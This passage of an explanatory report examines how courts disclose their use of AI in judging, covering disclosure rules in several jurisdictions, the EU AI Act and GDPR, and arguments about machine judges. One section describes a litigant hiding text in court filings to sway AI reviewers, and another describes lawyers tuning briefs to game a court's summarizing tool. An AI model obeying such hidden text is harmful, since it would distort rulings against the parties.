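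The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the guidance lists none. A judge who ignored the guidance and let a chatbot analyze the law would have no express duty to tell anyone, so the parties would have to infer the chatbot's use from the ruling.

New Zealand's guidelines state that judges do not need to disclose that they have used a chatbot. Support staff must discuss their own use with their supervising judge.

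In California, Rule 10.430 requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy covering its staff, and its judges when they are not deciding cases. Standard 10.80 covers judges when they are deciding cases, and only advises that a judge who uses generative AI to create content for the public "should consider whether to disclose" it. A ruling is content for the public, but a research memo that only the judge reads probably isn't, even if the judge adopts its conclusion.

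The Victorian Law Reform Commission compares these positions in a table that also includes Illinois and Canada, but neither fits well. It lists Illinois among the places that do not require disclosure because the Illinois Supreme Court says disclosure "should not be required in a pleading," a document in which a party sets out a claim or defense. That statement applies to what lawyers file and does not settle what judges should disclose. The commission lists Canada as requiring disclosure because the Federal Court has promised not to use AI, and automated decision tools in particular, in making its judgments without first consulting the public. That consultation would happen once, before the court adopted a tool, so it would not tell parties in later cases whether the tool was used in their own rulings.

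### Victoria's compromise

The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommended institutional disclosure without case-level disclosure for its own state. Judges would not have to disclose supportive uses of AI in individual cases, but the courts would publish an inventory of the AI tools that they develop, buy or make available to judges.

The commission heard arguments for and against disclosure before reaching this view. Victoria's Supreme Court opposed disclosure of AI that only supports a decision, and other courts made similar comments, although the Coroners Court thought judges should be encouraged to disclose. Groups that represent court users mostly wanted more openness. Victoria Legal Aid argued that courts unwilling to show their working, data or code should not use AI. Many people told the commission that the need for transparency grows as the tool gets closer to the decision.

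The compromise depends on separating support from decision-making. The commission's examples of supportive use include correcting grammar, building chronologies, summarizing, and helping with complex research on a single issue. It would prohibit AI that evaluates a case or predicts its outcome, and AI assistants that check and comment on a judge's draft. This distinction is strange, because a summary of a 500-page file that omits one email can change the result, while a comment that paragraph 12 contradicts paragraph 30 would usually improve the ruling.

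The commission knew that the line was hard to draw, and it cites a New York City Bar Association working group that had the same difficulty. It also chose not to list permitted uses in the guidelines, because any list would soon be out of date. That is a fair point, but it means that each judge will decide whether a use is supportive, and the parties can't dispute a decision they don't hear about.

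An inventory of tools that courts supply would also miss a chatbot that a judge opens on a personal account. It would still be better than no disclosure, because a lawyer who knew that the court had bought a summarizing tool could at least ask the judge whether it had been used in the case. So far this is only a proposal. The commission recommended that Victoria's Chief Justice consider developing guidelines, but the Supreme Court had told the commission that there were no plans to issue any.

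### The Learned Hand pilots

When the duty to disclose is narrow, a party may learn little about a court's use of AI, as two California courts show. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool that the company Learned Hand markets as an AI clerk. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Riverside County's court signed an agreement with the company the same month.

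The details come from CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), a news investigation that drew on contracts, emails and court policies. Los Angeles has a contract worth about $314,000. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, said six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool mainly for research, summarizing motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, which the judge can still change. Riverside is paying $10,000. Seven of its attorneys, who work on civil and probate cases, mostly use the tool to draft research memos for judges. The court said they do not use it for tentative rulings.

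Both courts' policies on generative AI require disclosure only when AI has written a document entirely. They would not require it for a ruling that AI drafted and a judge edited, or for one that a judge wrote from an AI memo. Few documents are likely to meet the condition, because any judge who follows the usual advice to check and correct the output will change something. The requirement is therefore most likely to apply to the judges who take the least care.

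The courts refused to tell CalMatters whether the people suing in these cases knew about the tests. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said that it was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, not on live cases, and that adoption was months or years away. If so, the parties to those motions lost nothing by not knowing. But the contract allows testing on live cases, and Slayton's description of judges using the tool to help draft tentative rulings sounds more like ordinary work than testing.

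The contract also includes a plan for testing the tool beyond civil disputes, in criminal, family and probate cases. It covers motions to suppress evidence and motions from people who want a court to reopen their convictions. Slayton said the court would not extend the tool until its leaders were comfortable, but officials would not describe in detail how they would judge that. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published any results. If the court extended the tool to criminal cases under its present policy, a judge could deny a prisoner's motion after reading an AI summary of it, and nobody would have to tell the prisoner that AI had been used.

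Several of the court's judges first heard about the Los Angeles contract at a presentation in March, after the pilot had begun. The judge who chairs the court's technology committee said she had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. Disclosure by the court would have helped its own judges as well as the public.

### Judge Smith's standing order

Sarah Smith, a trial judge in Madison County, Illinois, went much further, though no rule required it. In August 2026 she added a statement about her own use of AI to her standing order, which applies to every case before her. The National Law Review describes the order as one of the first known of its kind in the state.

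Smith had already ordered lawyers to tell opposing counsel when they used AI to answer written questions from the other side, summarize client records or generate evidence. She thought it unfair to require disclosure from them but not from herself. In her statement, she describes AI as a "productivity tool" for tasks such as editing and summarizing, and says she never delegates decisions to it. Her main AI tool is Westlaw's CoCounsel, which helps her research the law, organize complex cases and test rulings for weaknesses against other case law.

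Smith's order is more informative than an inventory because it describes what one judge does with a tool. But it is still a general statement, so a lawyer who loses a motion in her court knows that AI may have summarized the papers, but not whether it did.

The differences are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a judge uses a court-supplied generative AI tool to summarize the witness statements, relies on the summary to decide what to read closely, and then writes the ruling herself.

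| Rule or practice | What a party would learn |
|---|---|
| Colombia's agreement | The tool, model, company, date, purpose and prompts |
| CEPEJ's guidelines | That AI assisted with the part of the ruling about the witnesses |
| Judge Smith's order | That this judge uses AI to summarize material, with nothing about this case |
| Victoria's proposal | That the court supplies the tool, with nothing about this case |
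| California's standard 10.80 | Probably nothing, since the judge wrote the ruling herself |
| Los Angeles and Riverside policies | Probably nothing, for the same reason |
| England and Wales, New Zealand | Nothing, unless the judge volunteers it |

### Can the published reasons stand on their own?

Victoria's Supreme Court gave the Victorian Law Reform Commission the main argument against disclosure. It said that a court's reasons are judged on their content and an appeal court can correct any error in them, so it does not matter whether the error came from the judge, a clerk or a chatbot.

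For mistakes of law, this is largely right. If a ruling cites a case that does not exist, the losing lawyer can look for it, fail to find it and appeal. The appeal would succeed whether or not the lawyer knew that a chatbot had invented the case.

The argument is weaker for facts. Appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's view of the evidence, largely because the trial judge saw and heard it. If the judge relied on an AI summary of part of the evidence, there is less reason to defer on that part, but an appeal court can take this into account only if it knows about the summary. The New York City Bar Association's working group said that disclosure helps with appeals, holds judges accountable and lets parties object when a judge seems to have used a tool badly. It recommended seriously considering an ethics rule that would require judges to disclose AI use in decision-making.

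Judges also give hardly any reasons for many decisions. A judge may decide bail or a scheduling dispute in a sentence or two, which gives an appeal court little to examine, whether or not the judge used AI.

A judge who uses AI may also bring in material from outside the case. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, which adapts guidelines that Judge Herbert Dixon and colleagues wrote for American judges in 2025, warns that a judge who takes information or advice from an AI tool may rely on something the parties had no chance to rebut. Suppose a judge asks a chatbot how long a broken wrist usually takes to heal and uses the answer to set damages. The injured person's doctor might have given a very different answer for this particular wrist. A similar problem arose in *Gardner*, where the judge relied on pages that the defense had not seen. The Texas guidelines add that local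 rules may require judges to disclose AI use, and connect this with the duty to avoid private communications about a case.

This seems to be the best argument for case-level disclosure, and it also favors disclosure before the ruling. A footnote in the ruling helps with an appeal, but it comes too late for the party to correct the AI's answer before the judge relies on it. Colombia's rule does not clearly solve this, because a judge can comply by putting the whole record in the final decision. A judge who wants an outside fact could tell both sides before ruling and ask for their comments, which would make later disclosure much less important.

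### Is the tool like a law clerk?

Judges have long had help they do not disclose. A law clerk may write the first draft of an opinion, and the parties never learn which sentences are the clerk's. The English guidance treats AI the same way, as one more kind of preparatory work. The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that it evaluates Learned Hand against the standards it uses for clerks and research attorneys.

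The comparison works for some tasks. Nobody needs a notice that software corrected a judge's commas, and a rule broad enough to require one would produce so many notices that people would stop reading them. The rule might also miss uses of AI it was meant to cover, because judges like the fifteen in Jaitley and colleagues' survey who used a listed tool but denied using AI could omit a disclosure in good faith.

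But a clerk differs from a commercial tool in ways that matter to the parties. A clerk works for the court and must stay out of cases in which he has a personal interest. The judge can ask him why he left a witness out of the memo and expect an answer based on what he did. A company outside the court builds the tool and may keep its methods secret. A flaw in a popular product could also affect the cases of hundreds of judges, whereas a clerk's bad habits affect those of one. Shlomo Klapper, chief executive of the company Learned Hand, wants every judge and staff attorney to have an AI clerk.

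Most of these differences are reasons to tell the public which tools a court uses, so that outsiders can test the tools. They are weaker reasons to notify each party separately. A party needs notice more when the tool has handled the evidence or written part of the ruling, because a fault in the tool could then have changed that party's result.

The comparison also doesn't account for whether judges know how their staff use AI. New South Wales tells its judges to require disclosure from their associates and researchers, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission would encourage staff to discuss their AI use with the judge. Victoria's Supreme Court thought such a duty unnecessary because judges and their associates already have a frank relationship. That may be true in Victoria, but several of the American judges surveyed said they did not know how their staff used AI.

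### Private deliberation and the judge's prompts

Judges deliberate in private so that they can test an idea and abandon it without embarrassment or pressure. Their prompts can reveal a lot about this process. A judge who leans toward a landlord might ask a chatbot for the tenant's strongest case, and a judge who is undecided might ask for a draft decision for each side. Either request could look like bias to the losing side if it were published later. Victorian judges told the commission they worried that disclosure of their AI searches and prompts would affect their privacy and reputation.

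This is a serious objection to the Colombian rule as written, because the rule requires judges to disclose their prompts. It is a much weaker objection to telling the parties that the judge used a named tool to summarize the witness statements, since that reveals about as much as saying that a clerk prepared a chronology.

If a party has good grounds to suspect that an AI tool made the decision, an appeal court might need to see the prompts, perhaps in confidence, but they may no longer exist. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges to turn off the chat history in public chatbots, after which the company should permanently delete the conversations within 30 days. This is a sensible way to protect confidential information, but it also destroys the best evidence of what the judge asked. Kerala, in India, has tried to deal with this problem by telling its courts to keep an audit of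 every use of AI and of how a person checked the result. Such an audit can stay private unless a dispute makes it relevant.

### Equal treatment with lawyers

Smith's fairness argument appeals to most people, but what it requires of judges depends on what the court requires of lawyers. Canada's Federal Court requires parties to declare AI-generated content in their documents, so lawyers there could reasonably ask the court to do the same. Under the English guidance, lawyers need not mention responsible use of AI, though this depends on context. Treating judges the same way would mean that they need not mention it either.

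In England, the guidance tells judges that if a document from someone without a lawyer looks as though a chatbot wrote it, it is appropriate to ask about this and about what checks the person made. Judges have good reason to ask, because these litigants often cannot verify what a chatbot tells them about the law. But a litigant who asks the judge the same questions has no right to an answer.

A lawyer's declaration also warns the judge to check the citations before relying on them, whereas a judge's disclosure appears in a ruling, when the decision is already made and binds the parties. That is a reason to expect at least as much care from judges, but the same form of disclosure may not suit both. A lawyer may need only a line on a filing, while a judge who used AI on the evidence ought to explain what the AI did.

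### Would parties start writing for the machine?

If lawyers know that software will summarize their briefs, some will tailor them to the software. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case described by Mondaq, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid text in court filings to influence any AI that might review them. The plaintiff lost access to electronic filing because of this. The English guidance and CEPEJ's guidelines warn courts about hidden text.

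The case gives little support to the argument that courts should not disclose their use of AI. The court was not using AI to decide filings, so the plaintiff was only guessing, and anyone could make the same guess about a court that disclosed nothing. The judge also acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare the ruling, while checking the work independently, and evidently did not expect this disclosure to cause more trouble.

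Gaming that hides nothing is harder to prevent. A lawyer who knew which product a court had bought could run a draft brief through it repeatedly, changing the wording until the summary favoured the client. Richer clients could afford more of this. The risk is greater with a public inventory, which names the tool in advance, than with a note in a finished ruling, so it counts more against Victoria's proposal than against Colombia's rule. Courts can reduce the risk by requiring judges to read the original briefs, as the English guidance already does, and keeping the product secret is a poor substitute for this.

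### Does disclosure raise or lower trust?

Smith told the National Law Review that transparency about her methods increases public confidence in judges. Justice Perry of Australia's Federal Court fears that any use of AI to express a judge's reasoning, however limited, could undermine that confidence. The Victorian Law Reform Commission expects clear public guidelines to promote trust, and notes that distrust of AI systems is currently high among Australians.

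These are predictions, and the commission's evidence of distrust concerns AI in general. It does not show how a tenant would react on learning that a judge had used AI to put the documents in date order, or to draft the paragraph ordering her eviction. She could easily react differently to these two uses.

Smith and Perry may also both be right, because they make different comparisons. People might trust a judge who discloses AI use less than a judge who uses none, but more than a judge whose use they discover from a reporter. Disclosure might lower trust in the short run even if concealment would do more damage later. An experiment would need to separate these effects by keeping the use of AI the same and changing only what people hear about it and when. It would also need to include people with real cases and report winners and losers separately, since someone who has just lost custody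 of a child may react to a notice about AI differently from a volunteer reading about an imaginary case.

Even a clear finding that disclosure lowers trust would not settle whether courts should disclose. People who trust a ruling less after learning that the judge used generative AI may be overreacting to a harmless tool, or they may have noticed a real problem. If a court kept quiet to protect its reputation, it would be harder to find out which explanation was right.

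## What does European Union law require?

From December 2, 2027, European Union law will require a court to tell people when it uses a high-risk AI tool to help decide a case. Whether a tool is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how much the judge relied on it. Data protection law already gives people some rights over automated scores, but it is less clear how those rights work when a judge uses the score.

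The duty of disclosure comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act is binding in all 27 member states, unlike the guidelines from UNESCO and CEPEJ, which are advisory. Much like a product safety law, it places most duties on the provider (the company or public body that develops a system) and some on the deployer (the organization that uses it). For a court tool, the deployer is normally the court.

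### Which court tools are high-risk?

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or recommendations. A language model fits this definition, but a published table of points like the Public Safety Assessment might not, because software that adds up the points only follows fixed rules. A European court that adopted a similar table might therefore have no duties under the Act, even if the scores strongly affected who went to jail.

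Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. High-risk systems are legal but must meet extra requirements. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, sets out the principle that AI can support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own, so someone challenging a ruling that a machine had effectively made would need another legal basis, such as the right to a fair trial.

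The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains the most detailed reading of point 8(a) so far. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2, 2026, but the Commission released this draft in May and took comments until July 23. It does not seem to have adopted a final version yet. It plans to do so by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from the compliance company Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, can interpret the Act authoritatively.

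Point 8(a) refers to research "and" application, but the Commission thinks a tool that helps with either is covered. The tool must be for judges, others with judicial functions, or someone acting on their behalf, such as a court-appointed expert. Point 8(a) does not cover software for lawyers or software for running the court system. The Commission also rejects the argument that a tool is low-risk because a judge makes the final decision. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk tools, so providers cannot also use that oversight to avoid the high-risk category.

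This approach may leave a gap when judges put case files into a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's provider may never have intended it for judging. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its new provider, but a judge seems unlikely to take on a software company's documentation duties after entering one prompt. Colombia's rule avoids this problem because it applies to any generative AI tool a judge uses.

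### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
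- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing the file.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or behavior.

The Commission reads the four conditions narrowly. Software that labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a procedural task. General legal references may count as preparation, but an evaluation of the case or a recommended outcome does not.

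Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the AI Act's exemptions. They must document their reasons before releasing a system, show that documentation to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion article from a Dutch research program, warns that providers could use the exemptions to avoid the Act's safeguards. This would be hard to catch in a court. The Act does not require the court to tell the parties about an exempt tool, so they would have little reason to look up its registration.

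### Anonymizing a judgment and proposing a ruling

A family court might use AI to replace the names and addresses in a divorce judgment before publishing it. The software does not help the judge research or apply the law, and Recital 61 lists anonymization among the administrative tasks that do not affect the outcome of individual cases. The tool is therefore outside point 8(a), so its provider does not need the exemption and the court does not have to notify the couple. If the software leaves in the name of their child's school, the couple may have a complaint under data protection law.

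Suppose a small claims court uses AI to read a passenger's claim against an airline, find the relevant law and draft a judgment awarding her €400. This tool both researches the case and applies the law to it. Even though a judge has to approve the draft, the Commission rejects the exemption for preparatory work because such tools are so close to the decision and have so much effect on it.

The provider also could not avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the software into parts. The Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts and groups the facts, finds similar decisions, and suggests text for the ruling. The part that groups the facts would qualify for the exemption on its own, but the Commission would assess the system as a whole and treat it as high-risk. The Learned Hand tool in Los Angeles would probably also be high-risk in the EU, because it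 both summarizes motions and helps draft tentative rulings.

### The lines in the draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page that accompanies the draft, lists many other court tools.

| What the tool does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Selects precedents by analyzing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
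| Summarizes or selects the key arguments from a transcript | Possibly high-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Searches published case law and summarizes the results | Exempt |
| Lists factual questions that a judge's finished draft does not address | Exempt |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside point 8(a) |
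| Assigns cases by judges' workload and specialty | Outside point 8(a) |

Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The Commission excludes chronologies from point 8(a) because, it says, the software organizes the evidence without evaluating it. But software that builds a timeline from 2,000 emails has to select which events to include, and a judge may never open an email the software leaves out. The Commission also admits that errors in a transcript can affect fundamental rights, yet considers transcription a technical task.

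The European Commission is more lenient toward tools that check a judge's finished draft than toward tools that summarize the arguments, which is almost the reverse of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's proposal. The European position makes more sense, because a summary can shape the judge's view from the start, while a checking tool is used only after the judge has written a decision. The exemption for checking tools applies only if the tool does not suggest how to answer the questions it raises or otherwise materially influence the judge's findings of fact, but in practice a reminder that the draft ignores a receipt could easily change who wins.

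### Risk scores in criminal courts

A second set of rules applies to criminal courts because the Commission also counts them as law enforcement authorities under the Act. Point 6(d) of Annex III covers AI systems that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. The draft lists tools that estimate reoffending for criminal courts as high-risk and, because they profile people, gives them no exemption. An AI-based equivalent of COMPAS would be in this category.

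The Act also bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The Commission does not think the ban covers scores for people already convicted by a court or held by police on suspicion, because verifiable facts connect them to a crime.

Software that collects and sorts past convictions and probation reports for a risk assessment would be exempt as preparatory. This exemption could leave an important source of mistakes outside the rules, because even an accurate risk formula will produce the wrong score if the software adds someone else's conviction to the file.

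### Notice, explanation and oversight

For a high-risk tool that helps make decisions about people, Article 26(11) requires the deployer to inform those people that they are subject to its use. Recital 93 adds that the notice should include the tool's purpose and mention the right to an explanation. This is case-level disclosure, but it is much more limited than Colombia's. The court does not have to reveal its prompts or mark AI-written text, and the article does not specify whether the notice must come before the ruling. The duty covers only human beings, so in the small claims example the passenger would have a right to notice but the airline would not.

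Criminal defendants may get less information. For law enforcement uses, Article 26(11) of the AI Act refers to the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 directive on data protection in criminal matters. Its notice rules let member states delay, restrict or omit some information, for example to protect an investigation. Protecting an investigation is a good reason not to warn a suspect before a search, but a poor reason to hide a risk score from someone about to be sentenced. The directive also lets countries handle information rights over court files through their own rules of criminal procedure, so defendants' access may vary by country.

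Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after a court bases a decision on a high-risk tool's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other EU or national laws can create exceptions.

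This would help a litigant who suspects that a judge copied an AI draft. It would be less useful to a defendant like Eric Loomis, who wanted to see how COMPAS weighted his answers, because the article refers to the tool's role and does not directly mention its calculations. A court might also avoid the duty by saying that it did not base its decision on the output.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly weighing contrary information. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A judge has the authority to reject a system's draft but may lack the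 time or technical knowledge to find its mistakes. Neither article sets a minimum rate of overrides or requires evidence that judges notice errors, so a court could buy a well-designed tool and train its judges, and they might still approve every draft.

Deployers must also keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. These logs could help an appeal court find out how a judge used the tool, whereas the English advice to turn off chat history could leave the court with less evidence. But an appeal can easily take longer than six months, so courts would be wise to keep the logs until the case is over.

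A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. The public can search the entries for tools under point 8, which provides some institutional disclosure. Law enforcement systems are listed in a non-public section, so tools that predict reoffending may be harder to find than drafting tools.

The EU has given consumers a clearer right in out-of-court disputes. The Commission notes that, under 2025 amendments to the rules, the parties must be told when automated means play a part in the decision and can request a human review of the outcome. The rule applies even if the technology does not count as AI.

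### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk court tools were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still not ready.

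Courts that already use a tool may have longer to comply. The Act generally covers an older system only if its design changes significantly after the start date, but public authorities and their suppliers must make older high-risk systems comply with it by August 2, 2030. If courts count as public authorities here, a court that bought a drafting tool this year and left it unchanged would have until then.

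The date for Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, is less clear. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, including the rules on classification, notice and oversight, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk tools and the rules for classifying tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

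### Can a score be a decision in itself?

Data protection law is already in force and applies whether or not software counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent, and laws that include suitable safeguards. The article seems at first not to cover advisory tools, because a judge who reads a score and then signs an order has made the decision.

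The Court of Justice took a broader view in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, rated her negatively. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The agency explained the method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to almost everyone with an inadequate score. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the score worked and the agency would deny having decided anything.

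The same could happen in court if an outside agency scores defendants and judges detain nearly everyone above a certain score. The agency's score could then count as the decision, even though a judge signs each order. This test is more demanding than the one in *Loomis*, where the appeal court accepted the sentencing judge's own account of how little the score had mattered. But the evidence would be harder to interpret than in a loan case, since judges hear both sides and may agree with a score because they have seen the same criminal record. The Court of Justice also did not say how often decisions must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

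Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in decisions that fall under Article 22. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

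That would let a defendant like Loomis find out whether a mistake in his arrest record had raised his score, without the agency having to publish its weights.

The Court also ruled that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. This resembles the protective orders that American courts use in commercial disputes.

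These rights are weaker in criminal cases, where the Law Enforcement Directive generally replaces the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect the person. A law can authorize exceptions, but it must at least provide a right to human intervention. Because the wording is similar to Article 22 of the GDPR, *SCHUFA* may well apply by analogy. However, the directive has no express right to information about the logic involved, so a person facing prison may be entitled to less explanation than someone covered by the GDPR.

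Article 86 of the AI Act may fill part of this gap, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. AlgoSoc doubts that the article adds much where the GDPR already requires an explanation, but sees more value in it for decisions that are only partly automated. Most court tools are used in such decisions, since a judge still decides.

### Courts acting as judges

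All these rights are harder to enforce against a court than against a bank. The GDPR applies to courts, but data protection authorities may not supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. This limit, which is also in the Law Enforcement Directive, protects judges from pressure by a government agency. Member states can also restrict the rights in Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR where necessary to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

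The Court of Justice reads "judicial capacity" broadly. In *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), it held that a Dutch court was acting in that capacity when it gave journalists temporary access to case documents. Using AI to draft a judgment is much closer to the work of judging, so a data protection authority almost certainly could not investigate it. A litigant would have to raise the matter on appeal or with a supervisory body inside the judiciary.

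The position may be different for a score produced outside the court. Under *SCHUFA*, the organization that calculates the score makes the automated decision, and a probation agency or software company is not a court. A data protection authority might therefore be able to examine how that organization produced the score, even though it could not ask the judge how much the score influenced the decision.

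The AI Act makes a similar division. National authorities can check whether a provider has met its duties, but their work may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. The Act does not specify what happens to a ruling if the court failed to give notice. A litigant who learns after losing that AI drafted the judgment would have to persuade an appeal court, under national procedural law, that the missing notice is a reason to set the judgment aside.

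## Why should the decision remain the judge's?

Some reasons for leaving decisions to judges would disappear if the tools became good enough, but others would apply even to a tool that never made a mistake. For example, people would still disagree about what a sentence should achieve, and someone would still have to answer for the decision. Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act states that the final decision must remain human but gives little argument for this, and most courts' own rules give just as little.

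### Rules against delegation

Delegation means letting someone or something else make a decision that the law gives to the judge. The Canadian Judicial Council, quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, states that "no judge is permitted to delegate decision-making authority" to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, however capable. Hong Kong tells judges to make every decision "independently and personally," and Kerala forbids them to use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment. China's Supreme People's Court said in a 2022 opinion that judges must make the decisions however far the technology advances, and that AI output may serve only as a reference.

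On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court of Victoria published judicial guidelines on AI, though it had earlier told the commission that it had no plans for any. Judges must not use generative AI for judicial decision-making, and they and their staff may use only court-approved AI tools in case-related work. The guidelines define AI broadly, but the ban applies only to generative AI, so as worded it would not cover a risk score.

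These rules clearly limit what a judge may do today, but they don't show that the law should stay that way. A legislature that gave the power to judges could give some of it to a machine. The commission thinks Victoria might one day consider AI-assisted dispute resolution for some matters, perhaps small civil claims, if inaccuracy, bias and secrecy are reduced enough. Private arbitration may adopt it sooner. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, mentions an AI-driven platform from the American Arbitration Association. But people in an arbitration have at least formally agreed to it, and a criminal defendant has no such choice.

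Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, wrote in a July 2025 report that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge." If courts accept this, even a legislature could not replace human judges by passing an ordinary statute. But a rapporteur's report is not binding, and the human rights treaties do not specify a human tribunal, probably because their drafters had no reason to.

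### The case for a machine judge

One argument for automating decisions is that the present system works badly. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge is inconsistent from day to day. Ashesh Rambachan, who studied bail decisions in New York City, estimates that at least 20% of judges there make systematic errors in predicting which defendants will misbehave after release, according to Courthouse News.

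Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated how much a machine could improve on this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on New York bail cases to rank defendants by risk, and simulated a rule that jails the riskiest people first. In one simulation, the rule jailed as many people as the judges did and cut crime by up to 24.7%. When the researchers held crime constant instead, the rule cut jailing by up to 41.9%. They found that courts could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

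The gains are large, but they depend on several assumptions. "Crime" in the main figures means missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. However, the researchers found reductions in every category of crime they examined. Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved, so the researchers estimated this from similar people whom judges had released. If judges jailed some defendants for good reasons that the data do not record, such as a threat made in the courtroom, the rule would release people who are riskier than estimated. The researchers reduced this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges, but they probably did not eliminate it.

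The simulation also assumes that courts always follow the rule, so it can't show what would happen if judges saw the predictions but could ignore them. Across the wider research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results when they compare machine predictions with people's.

Researchers have also compared language models with judges on legal questions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. GPT-4o's decisions, like those of law students, depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Posner and Saran could not make the model decide more like a judge by changing the prompts.

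*Silicon Formalism*, a new paper, repeated a study in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade press article on the paper, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 50%. The argument that judges should decide because models cannot apply a rule correctly is quickly going out of date.

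Posner and Saran regard the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision. They do not conclude that machines should take over. The car accident experiment gives their view only limited support. The judges did not favor the more sympathetic party, so it is hard to tell whether they were departing from the rule on purpose. Posner himself said in his lecture that some simply made factual or legal errors.

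Other tests have used real cases. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave language models about seventy questions from one US Supreme Court term, and concluded that Anthropic's Claude consistently decides cases correctly. "Correctly" is too strong, since the justices often disagree among themselves. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply that language models "are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers," which allows that better models could become fit.

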